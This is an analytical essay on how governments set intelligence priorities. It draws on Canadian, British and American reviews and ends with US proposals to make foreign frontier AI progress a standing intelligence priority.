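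Leadership is the more convincing explanation for the growth at the CIA. The director at the time had made China his priority, controlled the agency's posts and money, and sent his deputy to tell another center that it would lose staff. The reorganisation was one of his tools, and its effect is hard to separate from that of his other decisions. A new center can make a subject look bigger by gathering people who already worked on it, but that alone would not raise the subject's share of the budget if the CIA counted spending the same way before and after.

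Another director might have made much the same shift, because both parties in Congress wanted more effort on China and the withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 freed people and money.

Burns spoke only for the CIA, which had requested $14.7 billion, or 28 per cent, of the $52.6 billion in the leaked budget. Other agencies own most of the satellites and intercept stations that supply much of the intelligence on Chinese forces, and their directors have not published comparable shares.

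### Records that could settle the question

Since fiscal 2007 the government has disclosed how much it spends on national intelligence each year, but it does not break the total down by country or topic. It also keeps secret when priority rankings changed, so outsiders can't compare spending before and after a change even for a single subject. The 2013 leaks revealed one year of spending figures and one year of rankings, but their categories do not match. Officials who make statements such as Burns's choose when to make them and have a record to defend.

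ODNI could measure the effect of the priorities much better with the records it already has. These show when each cell in the matrix changed rank, and the common codes link requirements and analysis to those cells. An evaluator could use them to compare topics that rose in rank with similar topics that did not. To detect relabelling, officers who did not know the original codes could re-sort a sample of the reports by content. The hours that collectors spent would be harder to recover, particularly for operations that produced nothing, since a failed attempt to recruit a source leaves no report.

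The annual reports on how agencies responded to the priorities may already contain a simpler version of this test. The agencies' reports under the 2015 directive would be the most useful to declassify.

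## Public lists and outside reviews in other countries

Canadian officials have already made a rough version of the comparison that ODNI's records would allow. Canada's Cabinet ranked its intelligence priorities from 2006 to 2016. After the 2014–2016 cycle, the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and Cabinet, compared the ranking with what the agencies had spent, what they had produced and what other departments had asked them to collect. In general, none of the three matched the ranking, except for one priority whose name is still secret. The agencies spent more on some lower priorities than on higher ones, and also received more requests about them.

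The comparison became public in *Review of the Process for Setting Intelligence Priorities*, a chapter of the annual report for 2018 by Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP). NSICOP had recently become the first outside body in Canada with access to classified information from all the intelligence agencies. No outsider had examined the priorities since the Auditor General did in 1996.

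The committee collected documents from every department involved and held hearings with eight organisations, including the main collectors, the analysts and some of their customers. It looked at who ran the process, how the agencies took part, and how they tracked spending and performance. But the law barred it from seeing Cabinet papers, so it worked from drafts and other documents that had gone no higher than deputy ministers, the civil servants who head departments. It therefore had better evidence of what the agencies did with the priorities than of what ministers knew when they approved them.

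### A ranking that effort did not follow

The mismatch between how priorities ranked and how much effort they received is the best evidence from outside the United States that a list can fail to direct agencies' work. The officials who reported this mismatch ran the priorities process, so they had no obvious reason to make it look ineffective. They compared the list with three measures of effort, whereas the CIA's inspectors in 1966 relied mainly on examples such as China.

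The spending figures were unreliable, though. In 2011 the government had ordered a review of spending against the priorities, but in the first returns, for 2012–2013, each agency measured something different. Some mixed the cost of intelligence with the cost of operations that merely used it. Costs also differ between subjects regardless of rank, since patrol aircraft cost more than a few analysts reading documents. The counts of reports and requests avoid at least some of these faults, and they support the same conclusion.

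The comparison also used levels of spending, which may never match a new ranking even if an agency responds to it. If a subject moved from eighth place to second and its budget doubled, it might still cost less than the subject in sixth place. NSICOP does not report whether subjects that rose in the ranking gained money.

In 2016 the government stopped ranking the priorities. According to NSICOP, it did so partly because of the mismatch and partly because departments that use intelligence but do not collect it complained that their needs ranked too low to get collectors' attention. This complaint suggests that rank did affect collection, at least for customers whose needs ranked near the bottom. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that some low priorities received more money than high ones, unless the better-funded low priorities were ones the collectors themselves cared about.

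Officials stopped ranking the priorities and ranked the more specific requirements under them instead. With no order, the priorities could no longer be out of line with spending. By contrast, the Auditor General had recommended in 1996 a more complete ranking and regular checks of collection against it.

### From Cabinet to the collector

Canada has more steps between the list and the collector than the Cold War system that Montague described. Cabinet approves broad priorities every two years. The ministers of defence, foreign affairs and public safety then send written directions to the agencies in their portfolios. Officials from across the government break the priorities down into Standing Intelligence Requirements and sort these into four tiers. Finally, each large collector scores the requirements on importance, tier, the minister's direction, its legal mandate and its ability to collect,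 and uses the scores to make its own internal list.

NSICOP judged these internal processes generally effective and was most impressed by the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign signals. CSE was the only agency legally required to provide intelligence in accordance with the priorities, and it allocated its resources partly based on them. The published report omits what share CSE spent on the highest-priority requirements. CSE's record fits Heffter's view that directives work better for technical collectors than for spies, but its legal duty could also explain that record.

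Senior managers at the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats such as espionage and terrorism, approved an internal list of requirements in September 2016. They did not approve another until April 2018, although Cabinet had adopted new priorities for 2017 to 2019. CSIS told the committee that the lapse did not materially affect collection because the new priorities and requirements did not differ fundamentally from the old ones.

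If CSIS was right, a revision that had involved Cabinet and a dozen departments required almost no new work from it. CSIS had a reason to play down its own lapse, but NSICOP did not name anything that collectors had missed. The committee's complaint was about accountability. Because CSIS was using an out-of-date list, it could not reliably report how much it had produced on the current requirements, so ministers could not know how well the agencies as a whole were covering them.

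Another slip at CSIS did affect its officers. Each agency drafted its own direction for its minister to sign, and the CSIS draft for 2017–2019 left out two of Cabinet's priorities. In one case, officers became unsure whether they were allowed to collect on an issue, even though Cabinet had made it a priority, the requirements ranked it very high and it fell within CSIS's mandate. The committee does not say whether anyone stopped work as a result. But the confusion shows that officers looked to the minister's direction for permission, even if they did not need a new list of requirements to know what was important.

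The requirements had also multiplied to more than 400, which every organisation at the hearings said was too many. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry and the largest customer, admitted that it needed to be stricter about what it asked for. The total was lower than the more than 900 requirements that the CIA's inspectors had counted for clandestine collectors alone in 1966, but Canada's agencies are much smaller and depend heavily on reporting from allies.

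### Counting money and reports

Officials introduced a new method for tracking spending in 2016. The armed forces used it carefully, even counting the hours that aircraft flew for intelligence. CSIS reported that 100 per cent of its 2016–2017 budget supported the priorities. That may have been true in a sense, since the priorities were broad and CSIS exists to collect intelligence, but CSIS could have reported the same figure under almost any list. To tell whether the list affected spending, a reviewer would need to know how CSIS divided the money among the priorities and how that division changed.

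Counts of reports were also misleading. In 2015 CSE found that its computers were linking each report to an average of 16 requirements because they matched keywords. A long report on one subject could count toward a second subject mentioned in only one line.

Suppose an agency issues 100 reports in a year. Two are about a militia, and 60 others mention it once in passing. A keyword count gives 62 reports on the militia, although only two would help someone who needed to understand it. If a requirement on the militia had been added that year, an official could cite all 62 as a response, even though the 60 passing mentions would have appeared anyway. CSE addressed this problem by having analysts tag each report with the requirements it was meant to answer. CSE also recorded whether at least one customer had read the report and whether it had met a need.

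Other offices continued to count reports in ways that raised their totals. The Privy Council Office's own assessment staff counted each item in a regular summary as a separate report and counted some reports several times if they covered more than one priority.

In 2015, officials had drafted a better framework that would have measured each agency's capacity to address each priority and its ability to shift effort when required. Nobody used it, because the prime minister's National Security and Intelligence Advisor chose a simpler system that could be ready within the cycle then under way.

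Ministers may have learned little about the trade-offs in their choices. As far as NSICOP could tell, officials mostly gave Cabinet examples of success. In one case, the secretariat running the process noted that spending on one priority kept rising while pressures on others grew, but told the advisor that it would leave this out of the update to Cabinet. In 2017 officials also considered giving ministers estimates of how many requirements the agencies could and would collect on. A much later draft had only a chart ranking the priorities by effort, without numbers. The committee could not find out which version ministers received.

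NSICOP still thought that the process had a "solid foundation" and was improving. It recommended stronger leadership by the advisor, a strategic overview for Cabinet of the requirements, better tools for choosing among them, and a consistent way to measure performance and spending. Most of these recommendations addressed weak accountability. NSICOP did not claim that they would change what the agencies collected, although ministers might well choose differently if they knew what they were giving up.

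### What the 2021 rules asked for

The Privy Council Office's *Canadian Intelligence Prioritization Processes, Background, and Analytic Aids* (2021) is an internal guide that became public in 2024 through the inquiry into foreign interference. Some of its sentences are nearly identical to sentences in NSICOP's review, so its writers had probably read that review. The priorities were still unranked and "intentionally broad", and CSE was still the only producer with a legal duty to follow them.

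The guide set out a more disciplined way to rank requirements. A department proposing a requirement had to fill in a form scoring the subject from 1 to 10 on three questions: how much Canada needed its own intelligence on it, how important it was to Canada's strategic interests, and how likely it was to affect those interests. In the guide's invented example, a requirement on the maple syrup trade would score high on the first question because Canada's allies would not cover it. The scores could inform the ranking, but a committee of assistant deputy ministers decided the final tier.

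The first question helps a small country avoid duplicating American work, but it also lowers a shared danger's score if officials expect allies to watch it. The lower score makes sense if the allies are watching. In 1996, the House Intelligence Committee's staff found that American agencies were neglecting low-ranked subjects because each assumed that another was covering them. Allied governments could make the same mistake.

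A diagram in the guide indicates that a round of requirements involved more than 200 forms and 14 charts, with one chart for each priority or theme. Since each requirement needed at least one form, the number of requirements may have fallen from the 400 of a few years earlier, but "more than 200" is too imprecise to be sure. The guide warned against "requirement creep" and told officials to ask whether a new requirement was worth taking resources from another. If no agency could collect on a subject, officials left it off the charts and recorded it separately as a gap, so measuring coverage from the charts alone would overstate it.

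The most useful change for judging whether priorities matter was a set of questions for collectors and analysts. They had to report any resource decision that had reduced work on a requirement, what had grown instead, and why. A change of tier was one of the suggested explanations. Honest answers would show what agencies had cut and whether the list was the reason, although the agencies would be judging their own motives. The American directive of 2015 had required something similar, but it did not specifically require agencies to report what they had cut. The Privy Council Office wanted Cabinet to hear about these trade-offs in regular updates. The answers are secret, so it is unclear whether agencies gave them candidly.

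### Detailed questions in Britain

British ministers have long approved a yearly paper listing what they want from the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which runs spies abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The Joint Intelligence Committee prepared the paper, which the UK Government (2004) calls the "Requirements and Priorities for secret intelligence" in a reply to Parliament's oversight body, the Intelligence and Security Committee. The oversight body wanted to see how a new requirement for intelligence on crime would feed into the list.

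The oversight committee also pressed for better timing, and in a later reply the UK Government promised that ministers would receive the Joint Intelligence Committee chairman's annual review before they considered the next year's paper. Ministers can only guess what to change in a new list if they haven't seen how the agencies performed against the old one. The promise improved their ability to hold the agencies to account, but there is no sign of how it changed the list or anyone's work.

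The Butler Review of 2004 examined British intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Postwar checks had cast doubt on a high proportion of SIS's human sources there. As in the American inquiries on Iraq, collectors had paid attention to the subject but had little reliable information about it, a problem that even a well-written list of questions could not have fixed because it cannot make sources trustworthy.

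In 2011 another government review of the central machinery built on Butler's. Its main recommendation on priorities, given in the UK Government's *Supporting the National Security Council*, was that the National Security Council's priorities should be the "lead driver" of the Joint Intelligence Committee's agenda. The Council, a committee of senior ministers, had been set up the year before. The change brought the analysts' programme closer to ministers' interests, but made it harder for the analysts to spend time on subjects that ministers had not thought of.

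By 2015 the council was setting Britain's Priorities for Intelligence Collection. The Independent Surveillance Review, by a panel that the Royal United Services Institute convened, describes them as detailed questions tied to particular policy objectives. They looked three years ahead, and officials reviewed them every year. If something unforeseen happened, the Joint Intelligence Committee's chairman could order a Temporary Intelligence Watch, as happened with the Arab Spring, the crisis in Ukraine and the emergence of Islamic State. The list had missed these major subjects, and the watches support Bundy's point that agencies turn to a crisis however it ranked before, although in Britain they had a formal order to do so.

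Britain's national list does not cover all of the country's collectors. In a more recent policy paper, the UK Government notes that MI5, the domestic security service, and Defence Intelligence "are not tasked through the IOP process". The Intelligence Outcomes Prioritisation (IOP) process succeeded the 2015 system. The government urges care to keep the two organisations aligned with SIS and GCHQ. So a change in MI5's work would not be straightforward evidence that the national list had an effect.

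The best British evidence of a shift in effort comes from the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members routinely receive highly classified material, according to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). In an earlier annual report, quoted in the UK Government's reply, the committee was concerned that other key work was "suffering as a consequence of the focus on counter-terrorism priorities". House staff made a similar complaint about the American tiers in 1996. Work on some subjects did suffer when another became more important, but the quoted passage doesn't separate the effect of the priorities from that of the terrorist plots themselves. The committee suggested separate, additional funding for the neglected work, and if ministers had agreed every time, the priorities would never have forced agencies to choose between subjects.

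### New Zealand and Australia

A list can also name the right subject without saying how to divide effort within it. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. A Royal Commission found that the agencies had concentrated their counter-terrorism resources inappropriately on Islamist extremism, though it did not consider this the reason they had failed to detect the attacker. It also found that nobody had made a system-wide decision to accept the imbalance. New Zealand publishes the headings of its national intelligence priorities, but a heading such as "terrorism" would fit almost any division of effort between Islamist and far-right groups. Unless someone sets that division in a more specific document, agencies will divide their effort out of habit.

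According to NSICOP, Australia's 2017 Independent Intelligence Review recommended that the government coordinate its intelligence centrally, as Canada and other allies had done. The review argued that this would strengthen ministers' responsibility and the agencies' accountability to the government. NSICOP took the recommendation as support for Canada's structure, but added that Canada had given its own central office too little investment and attention. The recommendation concerns how to organise intelligence and does not measure what a priority list achieves.

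### Canada releases its list

Canada had been issuing priorities inside government for decades when ministers released them to the public in September 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s Intelligence Priorities* (2024) contains 14 priorities under four outcomes:

| Outcome | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Counter hostile activities by states | Foreign interference; espionage; sabotage and cyber threats |
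| Advance Canada's prosperity and global leadership | Technology and infrastructure security; global governance; health, food, water and biodiversity; climate change |
| Defend Canadian and allied security | The Arctic; military operations; global security and stability |
| Protect Canadians from serious threats | Violent extremism; organised crime, cybercrime and border security; illicit finance; migration security |

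The list is unranked, and the requirements below it remain secret. It was meant to direct the agencies "into 2025". Cabinet renews the priorities every two years, so the list had probably been in force since 2023. Collectors would already have had their orders when the list was published, so its release gave them nothing new to do.

Internal papers confirm that agencies receive their instructions separately from the public document, which describes them. In a memorandum, Global Affairs Canada (2024) asked the foreign minister to sign the directive that put a new set of priorities into effect for her department. Governments avoid major new decisions during election campaigns, but when such directives fell due during one, the Privy Council Office (2024) advised that ministers could still issue them, partly because the step was routine and "not public facing".

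The ministers' stated aims were about trust, and they hoped the document would help Canadians discuss national security and hold the government accountable. The Government of Canada's announcement, *First publication of Canada's Intelligence Priorities*, states that the priorities ensure that intelligence resources go to the issues of highest interest and need. Priorities can serve that purpose without being made public. *Canadian Intelligence Emerges from the Shadows. It's About Time* (Shull and Den Tandt, 2024) calls the release overdue but "necessary and welcome" because the world had become more dangerous. That is an argument for telling the public more, whether or not collection changes.

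The list gives the public some means of holding ministers to account. A member of parliament can now ask why a subject is missing, or what the agencies have done about one that is listed. Ministers cannot easily deny that foreign interference was a priority if an inquiry finds that they ignored warnings about it. But the ministers' own document says that naming a priority "does not indicate level of intelligence effort", so a reader cannot tell from the list whether anyone has worked on climate change, for example. The remark appears in a passage explaining that subjects such as climate change and global health are listed partly to show that the government understands the need for more intelligence on risks that fall hardest on minorities.

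Canadians would need to know the spending on each priority over several years to judge whether the agencies followed their instructions. The government has gathered these figures since 2012–2013, but NSICOP had to black out even the total in its published report. Parliamentarians with security clearance are better placed to judge, and they found the mismatch between rank and spending through their review, not from the public list.

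### Too general to direct anyone

James Cox (2024) called the public list "thin gruel" in an editorial for the Royal Alberta United Services Institute. He argued that the 14 priorities covered nearly everything the government did, and that "when everything is a priority, nothing is a priority". In a professional organisation, he argued, a priority would identify a specific need in enough detail to justify assigning scarce collectors to it first. He also complained that the four outcomes described activities without any measurable objective.

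Cox is right that nobody could task a collector from the public list. "Global security and stability" covers a border war in Africa, a coup in Asia and an arms sale in Europe, and gives a manager no reason to choose among them. But the government never meant collectors to work from that list. The ranked requirements, with their four tiers and their forms, do the job Cox describes, and they would do it equally well or badly if the list above them were secret. His criticism is stronger as a comment on accountability, since vague aims are hard for outsiders to check.

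Publishing a list may still make it vaguer. NSICOP had to black out all the priorities for 2017–2019 in its published review, so the government evidently considered their wording too sensitive for the public. Drafters who expect publication must leave such wording out, and may also avoid naming countries that would take offence. Managers could then give somewhat less weight to a subject that is covered only by a broad heading. The British questions of 2015 could be detailed because they were secret.

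However, committees also produce broad lists when the lists are secret. Canada's priorities were already broad when NSICOP examined them in 2018, because they had to suit the mandates of many departments. That was years before anyone outside government could read them. The PNIOs of 1965 were also secret and just as broad.

| | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the list | Cabinet, every two years | The National Security Council, with a three-year outlook and yearly reviews (system of 2015) |
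| Whom it directs | CSE by law; other agencies through ministers' directives | SIS and GCHQ; not MI5 or Defence Intelligence |
| Is it public? | The 14 headings, since September 2024; the ranked requirements are secret | No, although the process is described publicly |
| Is spending tracked? | Yes, by priority each year, but inconsistently when NSICOP reviewed it | Parliament's committee can examine the agencies' spending |
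| What reviewers concluded | A sound process with too many requirements and weak measurement; effort had not matched rank | Other work suffered from the focus on counter-terrorism |

A government can also announce its security concerns without putting them on an intelligence list. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney released *The Plan for a Stronger Canada*, the country's first national security strategy in more than twenty years. The strategy calls for more Canadian collection and analysis but gives few costs or delivery dates, according to NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa puts economic resilience at centre of new national security plan* (2026). The government also promised to review the whole security and intelligence system, including its laws and oversight bodies, before it updates the strategy within four years. Defence24's *Canada focuses on sovereignty. Carney announces the 'Plan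 for a stronger Canada'* says a separate intelligence policy should follow in the coming months.

BetaKit's *Canada’s new national security strategy puts tech front and centre* reports that the strategy lists frontier AI among the challenges that Canada must weather, together with great-power rivalry, climate change and pandemics. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the projects that build them. The 2024 priorities' heading on the technological environment is already broad enough to include AI. For CSE to treat it as a specific task, officials would have to write a requirement about it, give that requirement a tier and decide which other work could wait.

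## Proposals for standing priorities on advanced AI

In the United States, two presidents, both of Congress's intelligence committees and at least one think tank have called for more intelligence work on AI since October 2024. Only some wanted to know how quickly foreign developers are improving their most capable systems. Others were more concerned about who was trying to steal American technology, or wanted the agencies to use more AI themselves.

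A hypothetical case shows how much these subjects differ. A company in Shanghai announces a model that seems as good as the best American ones. The head of security at an American laboratory asks whether the company stole anything from the laboratory. A White House adviser asks how capable the model is and how much better the next one will be. A general asks whether the Chinese armed forces are using it, and an export official asks whether the company trained it on American chips that another country had bought and passed on. A manager could file all four under "AI", but an agency might answer the first fully and still have nothing to tell the White House about the next model.

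### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 24 October 2024, gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review two documents. These were the National Intelligence Priorities Framework and the President's Intelligence Priorities, the subject of his July 2022 memorandum. The reviewers were to recommend changes that would "improve identification and assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the United States AI ecosystem" and to related industries such as chip design. Biden's reason was that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American advances in AI for their own security goals.

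The same memorandum cites foreign progress mainly as a reason to help American companies. Biden warned that competitors had made AI a top strategic priority and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government support. He told the director of the National Economic Council, rather than the DNI, to coordinate an assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantage, though the work would have required some knowledge of foreign companies. The assessment could cover chips, capital, skilled workers and computing power. The memorandum's classified annex deals partly with adversaries' use of AI and may contain other instructions to the agencies.

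A president can tell the DNI to change a priority, but Biden ordered a review instead. Any change then depended on the staff making recommendations and someone accepting them. The 90 days allowed for the review ended on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump returned to office. The government has not said whether the staff finished the review or whether the new administration acted on it.

A companion order gave agencies a longer-lasting task with a definite product. ODNI and several departments had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt them. They were then to keep the list current and take steps to reduce the risks. This task, too, was about protecting the American industry.

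It is uncertain whether the memorandum is still in force. Biden wrote it to carry out an instruction in his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded, but a memorandum need not lapse with the order that called for it. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policies, lists the memorandum as enacted and mentions no revocation. This listing is weak evidence, because the collection's maintainers could miss a change and presidents can replace national security directives in secret. Whether the memorandum is in force matters more for the supply-chain list than for the review of priorities, because Biden ordered only one such review.

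### A request for Tier 1 or Tier 2

The most explicit request for a higher rank came from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to promote American technological competitiveness. Around the time of Trump's return to office, SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* urged him to make foreign technology and economic threats a top priority for collection and analysis. SCSP wanted these subjects to rank higher in both the President's Intelligence Priorities and the NIPF, "with some issues being designated as either Tier 1 or Tier 2 priorities".

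SCSP argued that China was competing with the United States in technology and trade as well as in military power, while most intelligence resources still went to traditional security threats. It gave no figures for how those resources were divided. The CIA's growing spending on China does not show whether SCSP was right, because it covers the country's army, leaders and diplomacy as well as its technology. SCSP also warned that policymakers might stop relying on the agencies because they could get timely analysis from public sources. It wanted the agencies to shift effort toward helping the government protect American supply chains and intellectual property, and slow rivals' progress in technologies such as AI.

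SCSP proposed that a study come before the rank. The National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts write the agencies' joint assessments, would work with a new ODNI office for economic security and emerging technology to decide which technologies would matter most. They would also produce regular "net assessments", which compare two sides. For AI, this would mean measuring foreign models against American ones, so the analysts would need to know a good deal about American companies. SCSP therefore wanted them to draw on the private sector in the United States and allied countries.

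Officials would then use the council's analysis to set collection priorities. The CIA, the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Treasury would move resources toward foreign technology and economic subjects, especially in China. SCSP wanted them to look at each technology's future development as well as its current state. That would suit AI, because a description of last year's best foreign model may be little help in planning for next year's.

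SCSP did not say which issues should be in Tier 1, how many, or whether foreign AI should be one of them. Its heading also covers chips, supply chains, theft of intellectual property and predatory investment. A president could put chip production in Tier 1 and AI models in Tier 2, or leave AI models out of both, and still claim to have followed the advice. SCSP wrote that the agencies must "rebalance" while staying alert to older threats such as terrorism, but it did not name a subject that should lose resources.

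Some of SCSP's less prominent recommendations would address how intelligence requirements are written. SCSP wanted more staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, to hold security clearances so that they could "drive the intelligence requirements process". An official who decides whether to allow a chip sale knows which facts would change the decision, but without a clearance can't take much part in writing a secret requirement or read the intelligence collected in response. SCSP also proposed two-to-five-year contracts for outside experts, who could help the agencies understand what they collected.

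SCSP conceded that private companies and independent researchers knew more than the agencies about some subjects, including Chinese chip production. It wanted the National Intelligence Council to keep a library of the best outside studies for the president and other officials, and it proposed a national centre for open sources with at least 100 additional staff. It did not specify how much money or how many posts should come with the higher rank. If outsiders already know more about a subject, reading their work may be cheaper and quicker than raising the subject's rank.

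The new rank would be issued inside government, in a classified matrix, and would probably stay secret. But officials would present the net assessments to Congress and the public every year, alongside the DNI's Annual Threat Assessment, so outsiders could compare what the agencies wrote about a foreign developer with what that developer later released.

### One clause in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's clearest public statement that foreign AI progress should be an intelligence priority is one sentence in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In it, three of Trump's senior advisers recommended that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" where these "may have national security implications". Unlike Biden's review, this recommendation concerns the adviser's question in the Shanghai example. It also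 goes beyond setting priorities to collecting intelligence and distributing it, whereas Biden's staff only had to review priorities.

The advisers called for "collaboration" on this work between the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. There is a good case for involving them all. CAISI's staff can judge a model's abilities, the Energy Department's laboratories have experience with very large computers, and the intelligence agencies may learn about projects that no company has announced. But the advisers did not say who should lead, or set a budget or deadline.

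They assigned similar tasks more precisely. In the preceding item, they put the Defense Department in charge of regularly assessing, with ODNI's help, how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI in their national security establishments. They also told CAISI to lead research on whether Chinese frontier models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored answers, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. Congress would know which agency was responsible if either of those jobs went undone, but if nobody follows foreign frontier projects, each of the five can reasonably say that it was waiting for the others.

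The sentence is also broad. "Foreign" includes companies in Paris and Toronto as well as Beijing. The advisers did not define "frontier", so a project that qualified in 2025 might have fallen too far behind to qualify a year later. The advantage is that officials would not have to rewrite the standing priority each time a new model appeared. But a collector would still need someone to name the projects and say what the government wanted to know about each.

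The advisers gave no separate reason for the recommendation. Their introduction described a race for global dominance in AI, in which the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. They also wanted the government to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". These aims could lead to different questions about the same foreign laboratory, such as how soon it might catch up in the race or whether it controls its own systems well enough to avoid accidents.

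Marco Rubio, Trump's national security adviser, was one of the three signatories. Under Directive 204, he and the president decide the top tier of priorities, so he was in a position to turn the recommendation into a ranked priority. The public record does not show whether he did.

The plan is a set of recommendations, and nothing public indicates that Trump has withdrawn it. This recommendation has no deadline. If Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence still applies, the NSA could tell the president how far a foreign developer had got, but could not collect the developer's methods so that an American rival could copy them.

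### What Congress has written

Congress can require intelligence on a subject through the intelligence authorization act it tries to pass each year. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its title on AI covers how intelligence agencies should secure, test and buy AI for their own use, according to Carahsoft's *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by a company that sells technology to the government. Those provisions could eventually help analysts get through foreign technical papers faster, but they don't instruct analysts to study foreign AI.

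The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027, approved in May 2026, includes a requirement that is closer to a standing priority. According to IANS's *Ukraine intelligence support stays in focus in US Senate bill*, the DNI would have to provide an assessment before the government approved exports of advanced AI technology or signed an AI agreement with a foreign government. The assessment would cover the other country's export controls, its ties to adversaries such as China and Russia, and the risk that it would pass on sensitive technology.

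Unlike the Action Plan's sentence, the Senate's proposal names one official, the DNI, specifies what the DNI must examine, and links the report to a decision, so someone will notice if the report doesn't arrive. But export deals would determine when reports were required. The DNI might write often about Gulf countries that want American chips and never, under this provision, about a Chinese laboratory that buys nothing from the United States.

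The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own bill on 20 July. Rick Crawford, its chairman, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". Most of what is publicly known about that focus concerns American capabilities rather than the study of foreign competitors. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the bill would significantly increase funding to give the agencies access to frontier models for collection and cyber operations.

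Neither committee's public summary shows a standing priority on foreign AI progress. But committees also give the agencies secret instructions, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) refers to a classified annex. Such an annex could request intelligence on foreign AI developers and set aside money for it.

The bills had also not yet become law. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, reported in mid-October that the full House had passed the annual defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved a version in the Senate. The defence bill matters because the previous year's intelligence act became law as part of that year's defence bill. In November voters elected new Democratic majorities, according to Engadget's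 *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead in their reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order's text, as published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the legal meaning of "artificial intelligence" and leaves earlier presidential documents unchanged, so the Action Plan and Biden's memorandum keep their wording. But later counts of intelligence reports by title will show a sudden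 rise in reports on "super intelligence" in autumn 2026, even if analysts were doing the same work as before.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton, who had been DNI for only two months, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes Clayton's career in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution, including more than three years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

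Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises details of the task force's charter that *The Wall Street Journal* obtained. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Industry is to remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* adds that the report will consider what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The administration may then extend the task force or move its work to an agency.

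None of the reported tasks requires anyone to find out how far foreign developers have got. This is surprising because the administration's case for the force depends on the answer. Trump told executives in September that "we have a very big lead". Clayton told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of what adversaries might do. If the lead is very big, the government can spend longer on safety than it could if rivals were a few months behind. The report could still discuss foreign progress under the heading of risk, using whatever information the agencies already have.

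Clayton's two jobs could make it easier to establish a priority on foreign AI. He can change a topic's rank as DNI, and he hears what senior officials want to know about AI as chairman of the force. The force's members include the vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary, any of whom could tell him directly what intelligence would help.

So far, Clayton seems to have focused on domestic questions in the role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, wrote that he would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. On 19 October, Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that the task force was focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The task force is therefore not necessarily doing intelligence work, even though it is under the DNI.

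Clayton's task force was still active in November. The Justice Department had created its own on 13 October, and its duties include serving as the department's main contact with Clayton's, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department wants to stop foreign states, criminals and fraudsters from misusing AI. Its task force will coordinate prosecutions and recommend enforcement priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. These priorities apply to law enforcement and do not direct intelligence collection.

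### Subject, form and owner

The table sets out the main measures. "None stated" means that the public text or summary names no sum.

| Measure | Subject | Form | Owner | Money | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 (order; present force uncertain) | Foreign intelligence threats to American AI and chips | One review of the priority lists | National Security Council staff and ODNI | None stated | Not named; probably the officials who set the lists |
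| SCSP's higher rank, about January 2025 (proposal) | Foreign technology and economic threats | Tier 1 or Tier 2 for some issues | The president and the DNI, with four agencies moving resources | A shift of existing resources; no sum | The president and officials responsible for economic security |
| SCSP's net assessments (proposal) | American and foreign technology compared | Regular assessments and a yearly briefing | National Intelligence Council and a new ODNI office | None stated | Policymakers, Congress and the public |
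| AI Action Plan, July 2025 (recommendation) | Foreign frontier AI projects | A call to prioritise, collect and distribute | Five parties with no lead | None stated | Not named |
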